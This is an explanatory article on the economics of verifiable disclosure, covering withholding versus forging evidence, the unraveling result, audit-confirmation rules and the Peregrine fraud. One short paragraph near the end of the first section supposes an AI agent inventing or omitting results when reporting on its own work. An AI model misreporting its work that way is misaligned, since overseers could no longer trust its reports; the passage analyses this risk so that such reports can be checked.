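# Withholding and forging evidence: verifiable disclosure, the unraveling result, and reliable records in organizations run by AI agents

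## What it means to withhold evidence and to forge it

Verifiable disclosure is a topic in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions in which each party's result depends on what the others do. It covers situations where one party knows something that matters to another party's decision and can choose whether to show evidence of it. For example, a company decides which audited figures to show investors, and a driver decides whether to show her record to an insurer. Economists usually trace the subject to two 1981 papers, one by Sanford Grossman and one by Paul Milgrom. Both models assume that the informed party can withhold evidence but cannot forge it.

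When evidence can't be forged, a reader who treats silence as bad news can often force full disclosure, a result known as unraveling. But a reader who is suspicious of every gap can still believe a fake if forgery is possible.

### Senders, receivers and evidence sets

The *sender* is the party who knows something, and the *receiver* is the party who reads what the sender shows and then acts. If the sender works for the receiver, as when an employer looks at an employee's results, the receiver is also a *principal*. The sender's *type*, written t, is whatever she privately knows, such as the true quality of a product or the true state of a piece of work.

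The messages that a sender of type t can send make up her *evidence set*, M(t). *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) follows Grossman and Milgrom in treating each message as a statement of the form "my type lies somewhere in this range", and allows only true statements. Suppose quality runs from 1 to 10 and a seller's product has quality 6. She can state that it is exactly 6, or at least 4, or somewhere between 1 and 10, which discloses nothing. She cannot state that it is at least 8, because that message belongs only to M(8), M(9) and M(10).

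*Hard evidence* is a message that only some types can send, so seeing it rules the others out. In a game where only true statements are possible, "at least 4" rules out 1, 2 and 3. *Soft information* is a message that every type can send at no cost, such as "this is an excellent product", so it rules out no type. A receiver may still learn from soft information when both sides want the same outcome, because the sender then has no reason to mislead. If she does have a reason, the message itself gives the receiver no protection. Mechanism design is the study of how to write rules that lead self-interested people to a desired outcome. Kartik and Tercieux point out in *Implementation with Evidence* that theorists in this field long assumed all messages were soft, meaning that the same messages were available in every state of the world and could all be sent at no cost.

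Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, use the example of a rare coin. An archaeologist can show the coin only if he has found it, so the coin is hard evidence. He can also choose not to show it, because nobody can search every place where he might have hidden it. This means that someone who found nothing cannot prove that he has no coin, since a finder who hides the coin also shows nothing. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2026), in *Mechanism design for acquisition of/stochastic evidence*, build the option of showing nothing into their model by assuming that a sender can always say something, even if it is only that she has no evidence to present.

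To predict what people will show, economists look for an *equilibrium*, which is, informally, a pattern of behavior in which each side responds best to the other. The sender picks the message in M(t) that gets her the best treatment, given how the receiver reacts to messages. The receiver picks the best action given his beliefs after seeing the message. Those beliefs must fit the evidence, meaning that he puts no weight on a type that could not have sent the message he saw. They must also follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, wherever it applies. For example, if good and bad sellers are equally common and all of them stay silent, the receiver learns nothing from silence and should stick with even odds, but if only bad sellers stay silent, he should conclude that a silent seller is bad. Bayes' rule does not apply to a message that nobody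 sends in equilibrium, so after seeing one the receiver may hold any beliefs that fit the evidence.

### Ten inspections, three failures

A contractor has finished a house. An independent inspector has checked ten items and issued a certificate for each, marked pass or fail. Seven items passed and three failed. The client, who is the receiver, knows there were ten inspections but not their results. The contractor's type is the full list of ten results, so there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible types.

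Suppose for now that the contractor can choose which certificates to hand over, but that all of them must be genuine. The table shows what each of his options would establish for a client who took every certificate as genuine.

| What the contractor sends | Lists of results still possible | Description |
|---|---|---|
| All ten genuine certificates | 1, the true one | Full disclosure |
| The seven passes | 8 | Withholding |
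| An empty folder | 1,024 | Withholding |
| The words "the work is sound" | 1,024 | Soft information |
| Ten passes | 1, a false one | Forging |

*Withholding* means choosing a less informative message from one's own evidence set. The seven passes are all real, but they leave eight lists possible because each of the three missing items could be a pass or a fail (2 × 2 × 2). Calling a message "less informative" requires a most informative one to compare it with, which here is the full set of ten. Bull and Watson call an evidence structure "normal" when every type has a message that rules out every other type its evidence can rule out. They show that a structure is normal if people are free to present any combination of the documents they hold.

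*Forging* means sending a message that only other types should be able to send. Only a contractor whose ten items all passed should be able to show ten passes. To do so, this contractor has to produce three pass certificates that the inspector never issued, or alter the three he issued for the failed items.

Assuming the worst about missing results protects the client against withholding but not against forgery. If the contractor reports seven passes, the client can count them, notice that three results are missing, and assume that those three tests failed. They did fail, so the contractor gains nothing by withholding them. If the contractor forges three passes and reports ten, the client sees no missing results to be suspicious about.

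Counting certificates helps a client only if he knows how many inspections took place. If he does not, a contractor who passed seven of ten inspections can show only the passes and look like one who had seven inspections and passed them all. A contractor who had only seven inspections, however, cannot produce ten genuine certificates. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, interprets a sender's evidence set as a list of the types that the sender can imitate. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) gives the general condition that if M(s) is contained in M(s′), then type s′ can always imitate type s. In a model by Ben-Porath and colleagues, an employee whose work produced a result m can show the employer any figure from zero up to m, but nothing higher.

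The rules of disclosure also determine which kinds of withholding are possible. Jiang's main example is a new hedge fund that traded privately before opening to outside investors. The investors do not know when the private trading began, so the manager can drop the early weeks and show only the recent ones. She often cannot pick out the good weeks from the middle of the record. The contractor can be more selective, because he can remove any certificate from the folder.

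If the contractor can forge a certificate showing ten passes, that message is in his evidence set, even if the client thinks it isn't. If every contractor can do this for free, the message belongs to every M(t) and is soft information by definition, however official the certificate looks. Forging therefore exploits a difference between the evidence sets the receiver assumes and the ones that actually exist. A receiver who knows about the forgeries will stop treating the certificate as hard information.

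Real cases often fall in between, because forging takes effort and carries some risk. *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* (2024) includes a model of this middle ground, "weakly verified disclosure", in which a sender can fabricate evidence with little loss, but a false message still reduces its payoff more than a true one does. Every type of sender can then send every message, and only the difference in these losses separates the honest from the dishonest.

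### The same document from different hands

How hard a piece of evidence is depends on the message, the sender and the setting together, so documents can't be sorted by type into hard ones, such as bank statements and certificates, and soft ones, such as assurances. A bank statement is hard evidence of a customer's balance when the bank sends it to the reader. It is softer when the customer forwards a copy, because the customer may have edited it.

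Russell Wasendorf, the owner of an American futures broker called Peregrine Financial Group, took advantage of this for years. Peregrine was supposed to hold its customers' money in a separate account at U.S. Bank. In May 2011 the National Futures Association, the industry's self-regulatory body, sent the bank a form asking for the balance. According to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's *Complaint Seeking Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2013) against the bank, a bank employee confirmed a balance of $7.1 million on the form and returned it to the association. She also gave Wasendorf a copy. He put down a balance of $218,650,550 and sent his version to the association as well, so it received two different balances for the same account. Wasendorf pleaded guilty to criminal charges and received a 50-year sentence.

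The setting belongs in the definition because a reply is hard only if the interested party has no access to the route it travels. Peregrine's auditor mailed a request for the bank to confirm the balance, but the address was a post office box that Wasendorf secretly controlled, as the CFTC's *Release Number 6675-13* (2013) recounts. He filled in the false balance and forged a bank employee's signature. The reply appeared to come from the bank and answered a request the auditor had posted herself, but it was worthless.

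Auditing rules in the United States treat hardness in much the same way, though they don't use the word. Under *AS 2310* (2023), a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which sets the rules for audits of public companies, an auditor who wants a bank to confirm a balance must send the request directly to the bank, receive the answer directly from it, and check that the request is properly addressed. If the bank sends its answer to anyone else, the auditor should ask the bank to resend it directly to the auditor. The standard lists a reply from an address other than the one on the request as a sign of tampering. That check would probably not have caught Wasendorf, because the address on the request was already his, but checking the address independently might have.

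Auditors treat the hardness of evidence as a matter of degree, which they judge case by case. The PCAOB's general standard on audit evidence, *AS 1105*, ranks originals above photocopies and evidence that the auditor obtains directly above evidence that arrives through others. A newer paragraph of the standard deals with forwarded copies. When a company passes on electronic information that it received from outside, the auditor should either test whether the company has modified it or test the company's controls over it. This rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), however, an auditor may skip the separate test if there is no more than a remote possibility that someone modified the information enough to make it unreliable.

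The contractor's certificates can likewise be harder or softer evidence depending on how they reach the client, even though the paper is identical. If he brings photocopies, he can both withhold and forge. If the inspector mails certificates straight to the client, but only those the contractor agrees to release, the contractor can still withhold but can no longer forge. If the inspector mails all ten regardless, the contractor can do neither.

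### Integrity and completeness

A record has *integrity* if nobody has invented or altered any of its entries, and *completeness* if no entry is missing. Forging an entry removes the record's integrity, and withholding one removes its completeness. The contractor's folder of seven genuine passes has integrity but is incomplete because it omits the three failures. If the folder included those failures and an eleventh certificate for an inspection that never happened, it would be complete but lack integrity.

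AS 1105, an auditing standard, makes a similar distinction between the claim that recorded transactions occurred and the claim that the accounts include every transaction they should. The match is not exact, because the standard puts wrong amounts under a separate heading, but the reason for the distinction is the same, since the two properties need different tests. To check integrity, the client can start from the folder and ask the inspector whether he issued each certificate. The client could get confirmations for all seven passes and learn nothing about the other three items. To check completeness, the client has to start from somewhere outside the folder, such as the inspector's own calendar, and see whether each visit has a certificate.

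Removing an entry from a record presented as complete withholds the entry and forges the record. Suppose the contractor labels his folder "all inspection results" and puts only the seven passes in it. Every certificate is genuine, but together with the label they amount to a false claim that seven inspections took place and all of them passed. This is forging because only a contractor with that history should be able to send that message.

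The claim can also appear on the certificates themselves. If the inspector numbers them from 1 to 10 and prints "of 10" on each one, the contractor can still remove numbers 3, 6 and 9, but the gaps will show. To hide the gaps, the contractor must change the numbers on the remaining certificates, and the inspector can recognize those alterations. Numbering means that hiding an omission requires an alteration, which is easier to detect. Signed and chained digital records use the same idea.

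Courts deciding whether an omission amounts to a falsehood also look at what the speaker has already claimed. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company whose subsidiary stored a high-sulfur fuel oil. The company had not discussed a coming international cap on sulfur in its public offering documents. When it later announced a drop in contracted storage, its share price fell 41% and an investor sued. The Court held that the securities rule at issue, Rule 10b-5(b), covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because the speaker has left out a critical qualification. A pure omission is silence in circumstances that give the silence no special meaning. On this reasoning, an empty folder from the contractor would be a pure omission, the seven passes might well be a half-truth, and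 the label "all inspection results" would make the folder untrue. English law on false accounting is stricter about records. A person who dishonestly leaves a material item out of an account, for gain or to cause loss, counts as having falsified it.

An AI agent that reports on its own work may be able to invent results as well as omit them, so a reader who checks the report only for gaps may miss the invented ones. What the reader can safely infer depends on which records the agent could have cut short and which it could have written or changed.

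## A seller who can prove quality: why silence unravels

Suppose a seller knows that her product's quality is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, while the buyer knows only that the five values are equally likely. She can show him a genuine certificate of the quality for free or show nothing. The price equals the quality the buyer expects, so a product with a certificate for 4 sells for 4.

If sellers of every quality stayed silent, the buyer would learn nothing from silence and would pay the average, which is 3. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 would then do better to show their certificates. That would leave only sellers with quality 1, 2 or 3 silent, so the buyer should pay a silent seller 2. A seller with quality 3 then does better to disclose, and the price paid to silent sellers falls again.

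| Qualities still silent | Price a silent seller gets | Who does better by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 4 and 5 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | Nobody |

The rows are steps in an argument, not events in time. Buyer and seller can both work through them before they meet, so a seller with quality 2 shows her certificate right away. Every product sells for what it is worth. A seller with quality 1 gets 1 whether she discloses or stays silent.

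Sellers as a group gain nothing from disclosure. A seller who did not yet know her quality would expect a price of 3 on average whether everyone disclosed or nobody did. A seller who knows she has quality 2 would prefer that nobody disclose, because she would then get 3. But she can't stop better sellers from disclosing, and each time some of them do, buyers pay less to those who stay silent.

### The apple seller and the salesman

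*Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Hart and Grossman, 1980) contains an early version of the result, for bidders who want to buy a company's shares. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) generalizes it to sellers of goods. Grossman asked whether the law needs to make sellers disclose what they know, as well as forbid them to lie. He thought the answer was fairly obvious when many sellers compete, because good ones would disclose to stand out from bad ones. So he studied a single seller who will never deal with the buyer again, because that seller has the most to gain from misleading the buyer.

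His example is a seller of boxes that each hold from 0 to 100 apples. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should conclude that the box is empty.

Grossman's argument works without a certificate before the sale, as long as the seller guarantees her claim and it can be checked for free afterwards. For instance, a diamond seller can promise to take the stone back if an independent party finds that it weighs less than she stated. Buyers would treat a seller who refused to guarantee her claim as if she had said nothing.

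Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, modeled a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and chooses which ones to report. The buyer then decides how many units to buy, and the salesman's commission grows with that number. Milgrom called this a persuasion game and suggested that it could also describe courtroom battles and regulatory decisions. He proved that the salesman discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium in which the buyer acts sensibly on what he sees.

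That last qualification excludes one case. Suppose the buyer resolves to ignore every report and buy the amount that would suit an average product, and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. Neither can do better given the other's plan, because the salesman gains nothing by informing a buyer who won't listen and the buyer loses nothing by ignoring an empty report. Milgrom excluded this case by using a stricter definition, *sequential equilibrium*, under which the buyer must act in his own interest after any report, including one he did not expect. A buyer who sees proof of excellent quality will want more units, whatever he resolved beforehand. To ignore that proof, he would need *commitment*, the ability to fix in advance how he will respond to each piece of evidence.

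### Why no pool of types can survive

A *pool* is a group of types that differ in quality but send the same message. The quality of type t is v(t), and the price after message m is p(m). The general proof that no pool survives takes three steps.

1. A seller of type t can always prove her exact quality and receive v(t). If she sends some other message m in equilibrium, it must pay at least as well, so p(m) ≥ v(t) for every type that sends m.
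2. By Bayes' rule, p(m) is the average of v(t) over the types that send m, weighted by how often each of them sends it.
3. An average can be at least as large as every number in it only if all the numbers are equal. Every type that sends m therefore has the same quality, and m is not a pool.

For example, if sellers with quality 2 and sellers with quality 5 both sent the message "2 or 5", the price would be 3.5, so a seller with quality 5 would prove its quality and collect 5 instead.

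This is essentially Milgrom's proof. Grossman argued from the buyer's side. If a buyer pays the average price for a mixed pool, he gets a bargain whenever the product turns out to be good. The good seller could therefore have charged more by proving her quality.

The proof also covers cases in which the rounds never end, because it does not go round by round. Xu Jiang's Duke University lecture slides, *Module 4*, use the example of a firm whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The price of a silent firm halves each round, from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/8, and never reaches 0. Suppose instead that managers stay silent below some cutoff v\*. A manager exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so v\* must equal the average value of the silent firms. Their values lie between 0 and v\*, so the average is v\*/2, which equals v\* only if v\* is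 0.

"Full disclosure" has a slightly weaker meaning in Milgrom's theorem than in ordinary speech. The salesman may leave out data that would not change the buyer's estimate of quality, but in equilibrium he cannot hide anything that would.

### Assuming the worst as a strategy

A skeptical buyer assumes that the product has the lowest quality consistent with any message he receives. In the example with five qualities, he pays 3 after "at least 3", 2 after "2 or 5", and 1 after silence. A true message from a seller of quality t must allow for t, so the lowest quality it allows is never above t. No message can therefore earn her more than t, and proving her exact quality earns her t, so she has no reason to hide anything.

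A buyer can be skeptical without knowing how common each quality is, because the lowest possible quality is the same whatever the odds. He also doesn't need a history with the seller. Grossman stressed that the buyers in his model work out what silence means from what a seller of each quality would want to do, rather than learning it from experience.

Milgrom returned to the subject in 1986 with John Roberts to examine what the buyer does need to know. A receiver can safely assume the worst if he knows what the sender wants and what the sender could have shown. The contractor's client knew both, so he could read the missing results as failures. Now suppose a homeowner applying for a repair grant hands over seven results from the same ten inspections. She wants the house to look damaged, so the grant office should treat the three missing results as passes. A reader who knew that results were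 missing but didn't know her motive couldn't tell whether to treat them as passes or failures. When a receiver lacks this knowledge, rival senders can sometimes supply it.

Milgrom's model makes the strong assumption that the buyer can check a statement such as "I have reported everything I know," as well as the product data. In the terms used earlier, the buyer can verify both the completeness and the integrity of the record. Milgrom noted that one could drop this assumption by making the number of pieces of data random and unverifiable, but he did not pursue that alternative.

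He examined a buyer with limited attention, who can take in only k of the salesman's N pieces of data. The salesman therefore cannot disclose everything, and in one equilibrium he reports the k most favorable items. The buyer assumes that no unreported item is better than the worst one reported. Suppose a product has ten test scores and the buyer has time for three. If the salesman shows 9, 8 and 8, the buyer concludes that the other seven are at most 8. If the salesman shows only two scores, the buyer assumes the worst possible score for the third. Some information stays hidden, but on average the salesman can't make the hidden part look better than it is.

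### What each condition contributes

The theorem depends on five conditions besides the ban on forging. One is that the buyer knows the seller is informed. If he thinks she may have no certificate, a seller with a bad one can pass for a seller with none, so silence no longer proves bad quality.

Disclosure must also be free. In the last round of the example, a seller with quality 2 gains only 0.5 by showing her certificate, so a fee of 0.6 would keep her silent, like the seller with quality 1. Grossman acknowledged that his theorem fails when disclosure is costly.

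Every type of seller needs a message that no worse type can send. For a seller with quality 4, proof of "at least 4" is enough. But suppose the only certificate is a pass mark that qualities 3, 4 and 5 can all show. The buyer then pays 4 for a product with the mark and 1.5 for one without, and sellers with quality 5 cannot distinguish themselves from those with quality 3 or 4.

Wu (2022), in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, gives an example from hiring. A firm can put an applicant in finance, put him in accounting, or reject him, and every applicant likes finance best. Skilled applicants hold a degree that proves they are skilled, but not whether they trained as financial analysts or as accountants. In the best equilibrium for the applicants, accountants claim to be analysts half the time, and the firm offers the finance job to only half of the degree holders who ask for it. If accountants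 also had a certificate proving their training, they could guarantee the accounting job by showing it.

When sellers can't document quality, a warranty can sometimes substitute for proof, as Grossman showed in the second half of his paper. Suppose a car is worth $10,000 to a buyer if it runs and $4,000 if it breaks down. A good car breaks down 10% of the time and a bad one 50% of the time, but the seller can't prove which she has. She can still promise to pay the buyer $6,000 if the car breaks down. With that warranty, the buyer gets $10,000 of value whether or not the car breaks down, so he'll pay $10,000 without knowing its quality. After warranty costs, the seller of a good car keeps $9,400 on average, and the seller of a bad one keeps $7,000.

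Now suppose a seller offers her car for $8,500 with no warranty. Compared with the warranty deal, she would lose $900 if the car were good and gain $1,500 if it were bad. The buyer should conclude that the car is bad and refuse, because a bad car without a warranty is worth only $7,000 on average. Offering less than full cover thus has the same effect as silence about quality. The argument holds only if anyone can easily verify a breakdown and the buyer can't cause one himself.

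The first of the remaining two conditions is that all types want to move the receiver's beliefs in the same direction, as sellers do when they all want the buyer to expect higher quality. The second is that the receiver's response rises with every improvement in his beliefs, however small. Milgrom's buyer meets this condition because he can buy any quantity, including fractions of a unit. If he becomes slightly more optimistic, he buys slightly more, so a seller always gains by raising the buyer's estimate of quality.

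### Senders who do not all want the same thing

In 1990 Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, Andrew Postlewaite and Kotaro Suzumura extended the result to settings where the sender's wishes are more complicated, setting out conditions on preferences under which every equilibrium is fully revealing. Suppose, for example, that rival firms can prove their production costs to each other. A firm with low costs wants its rivals to know, because they'll expect it to produce a lot and will cut their own output. A firm that stays silent therefore looks like one with high costs.

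Daniel Seidmann and Eyal Winter (1997) allowed the sender's favorite response to depend on her type, so the types no longer all want the receiver to believe the highest number. Suppose a manager's division needs a budget of t. Head office wants to grant exactly t, and she wants t + 1. A manager who needs 2 would like to receive 3, but she does not want head office to think she needs 5, because a budget of 5 is further from her ideal than a budget of 2. Skepticism still works here. If a manager's message is vague, head office can assume the lowest need consistent with it. She prefers the budget that fits her true need to any smaller one, so she would have done at least as well by being exact.

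The lowest need in this example is what economists call a *worst-case type*. Ali and colleagues, who take the idea from Seidmann and Winter and from later work by Jeanne Hagenbach, Frédéric Koessler and Eduardo Perez-Richet (2014), require one for every message. Any type that could send the message must prefer revealing itself to being mistaken for the worst-case type. Some situations have no such type. Suppose an employee is suited either to sales or to research, and each kind of employee wants the other kind's job. If she says only that she is suited to one or the other, whichever the employer assumes will please one kind, so neither assumption deters both kinds from being vague.

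Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet studied groups whose members share evidence and then all choose actions. As Wu points out, their conditions guarantee that a fully revealing equilibrium exists but not that it is the only one. A receiver can count on full disclosure only if there is no other equilibrium, because otherwise the group may end up in a different one.

Wu gives conditions under which full disclosure is the only equilibrium. The sender must be able to prove any true fact and must always prefer a higher response. The receiver must have diminishing marginal utility, meaning each further increase in his action is worth less to him than the one before. Wu's result extends Milgrom's theorem to more kinds of receivers.

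### When the buyer can only say yes or no

Many decisions allow only a few responses. A bank approves a loan or rejects it, and a client accepts a finished house or refuses it. In such cases, sellers of different quality can pool even though each could prove her quality perfectly and for free.

If the price in the five-quality example is fixed at 3.5 for any product, the buyer chooses only whether to buy. He buys if he expects quality of at least 3.5. If he knew the quality, he would buy only 4 and 5, and if he knew nothing, he would refuse, because the average is 3. But if sellers with qualities 2, 3, 4 and 5 all prove only that their product is "at least 2", he buys, because their average quality is 3.5. Sellers with quality 4 or 5 would gain nothing by proving more, because they already sell at the only price available. A seller with quality 1 can't join them, because "at least 2" would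 be false. Four of the five qualities therefore sell, compared with two under full disclosure.

The earlier proof fails at its first step. When the price moved with expected quality, a seller with quality 5 received only 3.5 in the pool and could recover the difference with a certificate. Here, a certificate gets her the same sale as the vague message.

The buyer is worse off in the pool. Under full disclosure he would gain 0.5 on quality 4 and 1.5 on quality 5, an average of 0.4 for each seller he meets. In the pool, his losses on qualities 2 and 3 cancel those gains, so his average gain is zero.

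The buyer can't fix this just by deciding to be skeptical and treating "at least 2" as 2. If he could commit to refusing anything short of proof of quality 4, the sellers who had it would show it and he would get his 0.4 back. Without commitment, his beliefs have to match how sellers behave. Four equally common types send "at least 2", so by Bayes' rule he should expect 3.5. He is free to assume the worst only after messages that nobody sends in equilibrium. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, in which he refuses vague messages and good sellers avoid them because they expect him to. The rules of the game don't determine which of the two equilibria occurs.

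Titova (2022), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, studied which groups of types can win approval when the sender always wants it. A group can win approval in equilibrium if it includes every type that a fully informed receiver would approve, since those types could otherwise prove themselves, and if the receiver doesn't lose on average by approving the whole group. Titova proved this for a continuous range of types. In the example, four groups meet both conditions: qualities 4 and 5 alone, those two with 3, those two with 2, and all four together. The group of 2, 4 and 5 is strange because a seller with quality 3 fails to sell while a worse one succeeds. She can't truthfully say "2, 4 or 5", and the buyer is skeptical of any other claim that doesn't prove he should buy.

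Titova applied the theorem to a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. Defendants' guilt is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the judge wants to convict those who are at least 70% guilty. If the prosecutor proves "at least 40% guilty" whenever it is true, half of that group meets the judge's threshold, which is just enough for her to convict them all. The judge therefore convicts 60% of defendants, even though she would want to acquit 70% of all defendants. The prosecutor could not do better even by committing in advance to a rule for what the judge will learn.

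The trick requires a range of types. If defendants were either guilty or innocent, the prosecutor's only vague message would be "guilty or innocent", which is true of everyone. A judge who convicted on that message would have to convict every defendant, and she would not do that because most are innocent. Titova and Kun Zhang (2025) later studied a more general game in which the receiver has any finite number of possible actions.

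Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, looked more closely at receivers with several options. In their example, a buyer can choose nothing, a product, or the product with an add-on. Quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer takes the product if he expects quality of at least 1/2, and adds the add-on if he expects at least 3/4. The seller earns 1 from selling both and 1/2 from selling the product alone.

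In the equilibrium that is best for the seller, sellers with quality above 11/16 send the same message as those with quality between 1/4 and 5/16. The average quality in that group is exactly 3/4, so the buyer takes the add-on. Sellers with quality between 5/16 and 11/16 form another group, which averages 1/2, and they sell the product alone. Sellers between 1/4 and 5/16 therefore do better than those in the middle group, whose products are better. The seller can't always do this well. If the product alone earned 0.6, her ideal scheme would put some qualities above 3/4 in the middle group, but sellers with those qualities would prove their quality and sell the add-on instead.

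The number of actions available to the receiver also affects Grossman's original policy question, which was whether the law should require disclosure. He concluded that such a law has no benefit if disclosure is free, since sellers will disclose anyway. He asked readers to view this conclusion with "extreme caution" because it might not hold where disclosure has a cost. Shishkin and colleagues find that it can fail even when disclosure is free. If the receiver has only a few possible actions, voluntary disclosure can leave many low types mixed in with high ones, and the receiver can do much worse than under mandatory disclosure.

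### When the receiver sets the price

Unraveling can also fail when the person reading the evidence has the bargaining power. In the examples so far, a good type gained by proving itself. But suppose a buyer has evidence of how much she values a product, and the seller sets a price after reading what she discloses. If she proves that the product is worth 5 to her, he charges 5, and she gains nothing from buying it. Full disclosure never benefits her, so she has no reason to leave a pool by proving her exact value.

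Suppose the buyer's value is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 with equal probability and the seller has no costs. The table compares three equilibria of this game.

| What the buyer shows | Price | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Either "1 or 2" or "at least 3" | 1 or 3 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Her exact value | Her exact value | 0 | 3 |

In the middle row, a buyer who proves that her value is 1 or 2 gets a price of 1, since raising it to 2 would earn the seller no more on average. A buyer who proves a value of at least 3 gets a price of 3. Both sides do better than if the buyer showed nothing, because buyers with low values now buy the product.

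Skepticism sustains all three equilibria, but here the worst belief the seller can hold, from the buyer's point of view, is that her value is the highest possible. If she sends an unexpected message, he assumes the highest value consistent with it and charges that much. She gains nothing by doing so, so she keeps to the expected message. The same kind of assumption drove sellers to disclose everything in the earlier examples, but here it can support partial disclosure or none.

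Ali and colleagues proved a general theorem for such cases. They showed that voluntary disclosure has equilibria with average payoffs arbitrarily close to any pair the two sides could reach if the sender committed in advance to a rule for revealing information. The theorem requires that the sender never gains by fully revealing her type rather than leaving the receiver uncertain, that every message has a worst-case type, and that small changes in the receiver's beliefs and actions have only small effects on his payoff. If any of these assumptions fails, the conclusion fails in some settings.

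The theorem also applies outside pricing. Suppose one politician proposes a policy and another can veto it, which leaves the policy at the status quo of 0. A vetoer whose ideal policy is 3 will accept anything up to 6, since 6 is as far from 3 as 0 is. If she proves that her ideal is 3, a proposer who wants the highest number will offer 6, and she will be no better off than under the status quo.

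Insurance is a more contested case. Since 2008, American law has prohibited health insurers from basing their contracts on genetic test results. One argument for such a ban is that disclosure would otherwise unravel. If customers may show good results, those who stay silent will look like bad risks, and everyone will have to disclose. Ali and colleagues find that this need not happen when a single insurer sets the terms. In some equilibria, customers do almost as well as under the best possible rule for revealing their risk, but in others they do worse than if they had no way to disclose. Whether a ban would help them depends on which equilibrium they and the insurer would reach without it.

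## A manager who may have nothing to show: when silence can be innocent

The buyer in the last section knew that the seller held a certificate, but readers of evidence often don't know whether there is any to disclose. Many company managers prepare forecasts of annual earnings, for example, but investors can't tell whether a given manager has one. A manager with a bad forecast can say nothing and hope investors think she doesn't have one.

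Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers hold back forecasts like these, which would move the share price if released but wouldn't affect the firm's later earnings. One of his answers was that investors don't know whether the manager has anything to release. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, developed this idea. In their model, the manager has hard evidence of her firm's value with probability p, and otherwise has none. If she has none, she can't prove it, just as the archaeologist couldn't prove he had found no coin.

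### Where unraveling stops

Suppose a firm's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and investors pay what they expect it to be worth. A manager with evidence discloses it if the value is above a cutoff, t, which equals the price that silent firms get.

Silent managers come in two groups. A share 1 − p of all managers have no evidence, and their firms are worth 1/2 on average. A further share, pt, have evidence of a value below t and are hiding it, and their firms are worth t/2 on average. The price of silence is the weighted average of the two:

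t = [(1 − p) × 1/2 + pt × t/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Multiplying out gives pt² + 2(1 − p)t − (1 − p) = 0, and the positive solution is

t = (√(1 − p) − (1 − p)) / p

| Chance that the manager has evidence, p | Cutoff and price of silence, t | Managers who stay silent | Silent managers who are hiding evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
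| 0.9999 | 0.01 | 1% | 99% |

Unraveling begins as it did with the seller, but it soon stops. With p = 0.5, the price when a manager stays silent starts at 0.5, falls to 0.417 once managers who can show a value above 0.5 disclose, falls again to 0.414, and then hardly moves. Managers without evidence have to stay silent, and they keep the silent group's average up.

Investors can't fix this by assuming the worst, because Bayes' rule requires them to allow for managers who have nothing to show. They are already as skeptical as the rule permits, since no other cutoff would justify pricing silent firms below 0.41. Lowering the cutoff would remove below-average firms from the silent group, and raising it would add above-average ones, so either change would raise the group's average. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, trace this "minimum principle" to work published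 in 2011.

Investors break even on average, so the managers who hide bad evidence gain at the expense of those who have none. When p = 0.5, a firm without evidence is worth 0.5 on average and sells for 0.41, while a firm whose manager is hiding something is worth 0.21 on average and also sells for 0.41. Jung and Kwon's general condition for the cutoff expresses the same balance. If μ is the average value of all firms and F(x) is the probability that a firm is worth less than x, then

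(1 − p)(μ − t) = p × ∫ F(x) dx, taken over values up to t

The left side is what managers without evidence lose as a group, and the right side is what the hiders gain.

Only one cutoff can satisfy this condition, whereas the yes-or-no buyer of the last section faced several possible equilibria. Bertomeu and colleagues explain why by supposing that two different prices for a silent firm were both possible in equilibrium. Every manager would do at least as well under the higher price, and some would do better, so managers as a whole would receive more. But investors always pay what firms are worth on average, so the total managers receive must be the same in both equilibria.

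Outside news can expose a manager who has been withholding evidence. If investors learn from another source that the firm is in trouble, its share price may fall below the value her evidence supports. She will then release the evidence to show that the firm is in less trouble than investors fear, and Kwon points out that this reveals she had been withholding it.

### When disclosure costs money

Robert Verrecchia (1983), following work by Boyan Jovanovic, gave a different reason for silence. In his model, everyone knows the manager has evidence, but showing it costs c. She may have to pay someone to verify it, or competitors may be able to use it against the firm.

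With values between 0 and 1 as before, firms below the cutoff t stay silent and are worth t/2 on average. A manager exactly at the cutoff gets t − c if she discloses and t/2 if she doesn't. She is indifferent between the two, so t = 2c. The bottom tenth of firms stay silent if the cost is 0.05, and the bottom 40% do if it is 0.2. If the cost is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

A disclosure cost of 0.207 therefore produces the same cutoff, 0.414, as a 50% chance that the manager has no evidence. But when disclosure is costly, silent firms sell for only 0.207, because investors know they are all below the cutoff. When investors are unsure whether the manager has evidence, silent firms sell for 0.414, because many of them are ordinary firms with nothing to show. Disclosure costs also use up resources, whereas in Dye's model money only moves from one group of managers to another.

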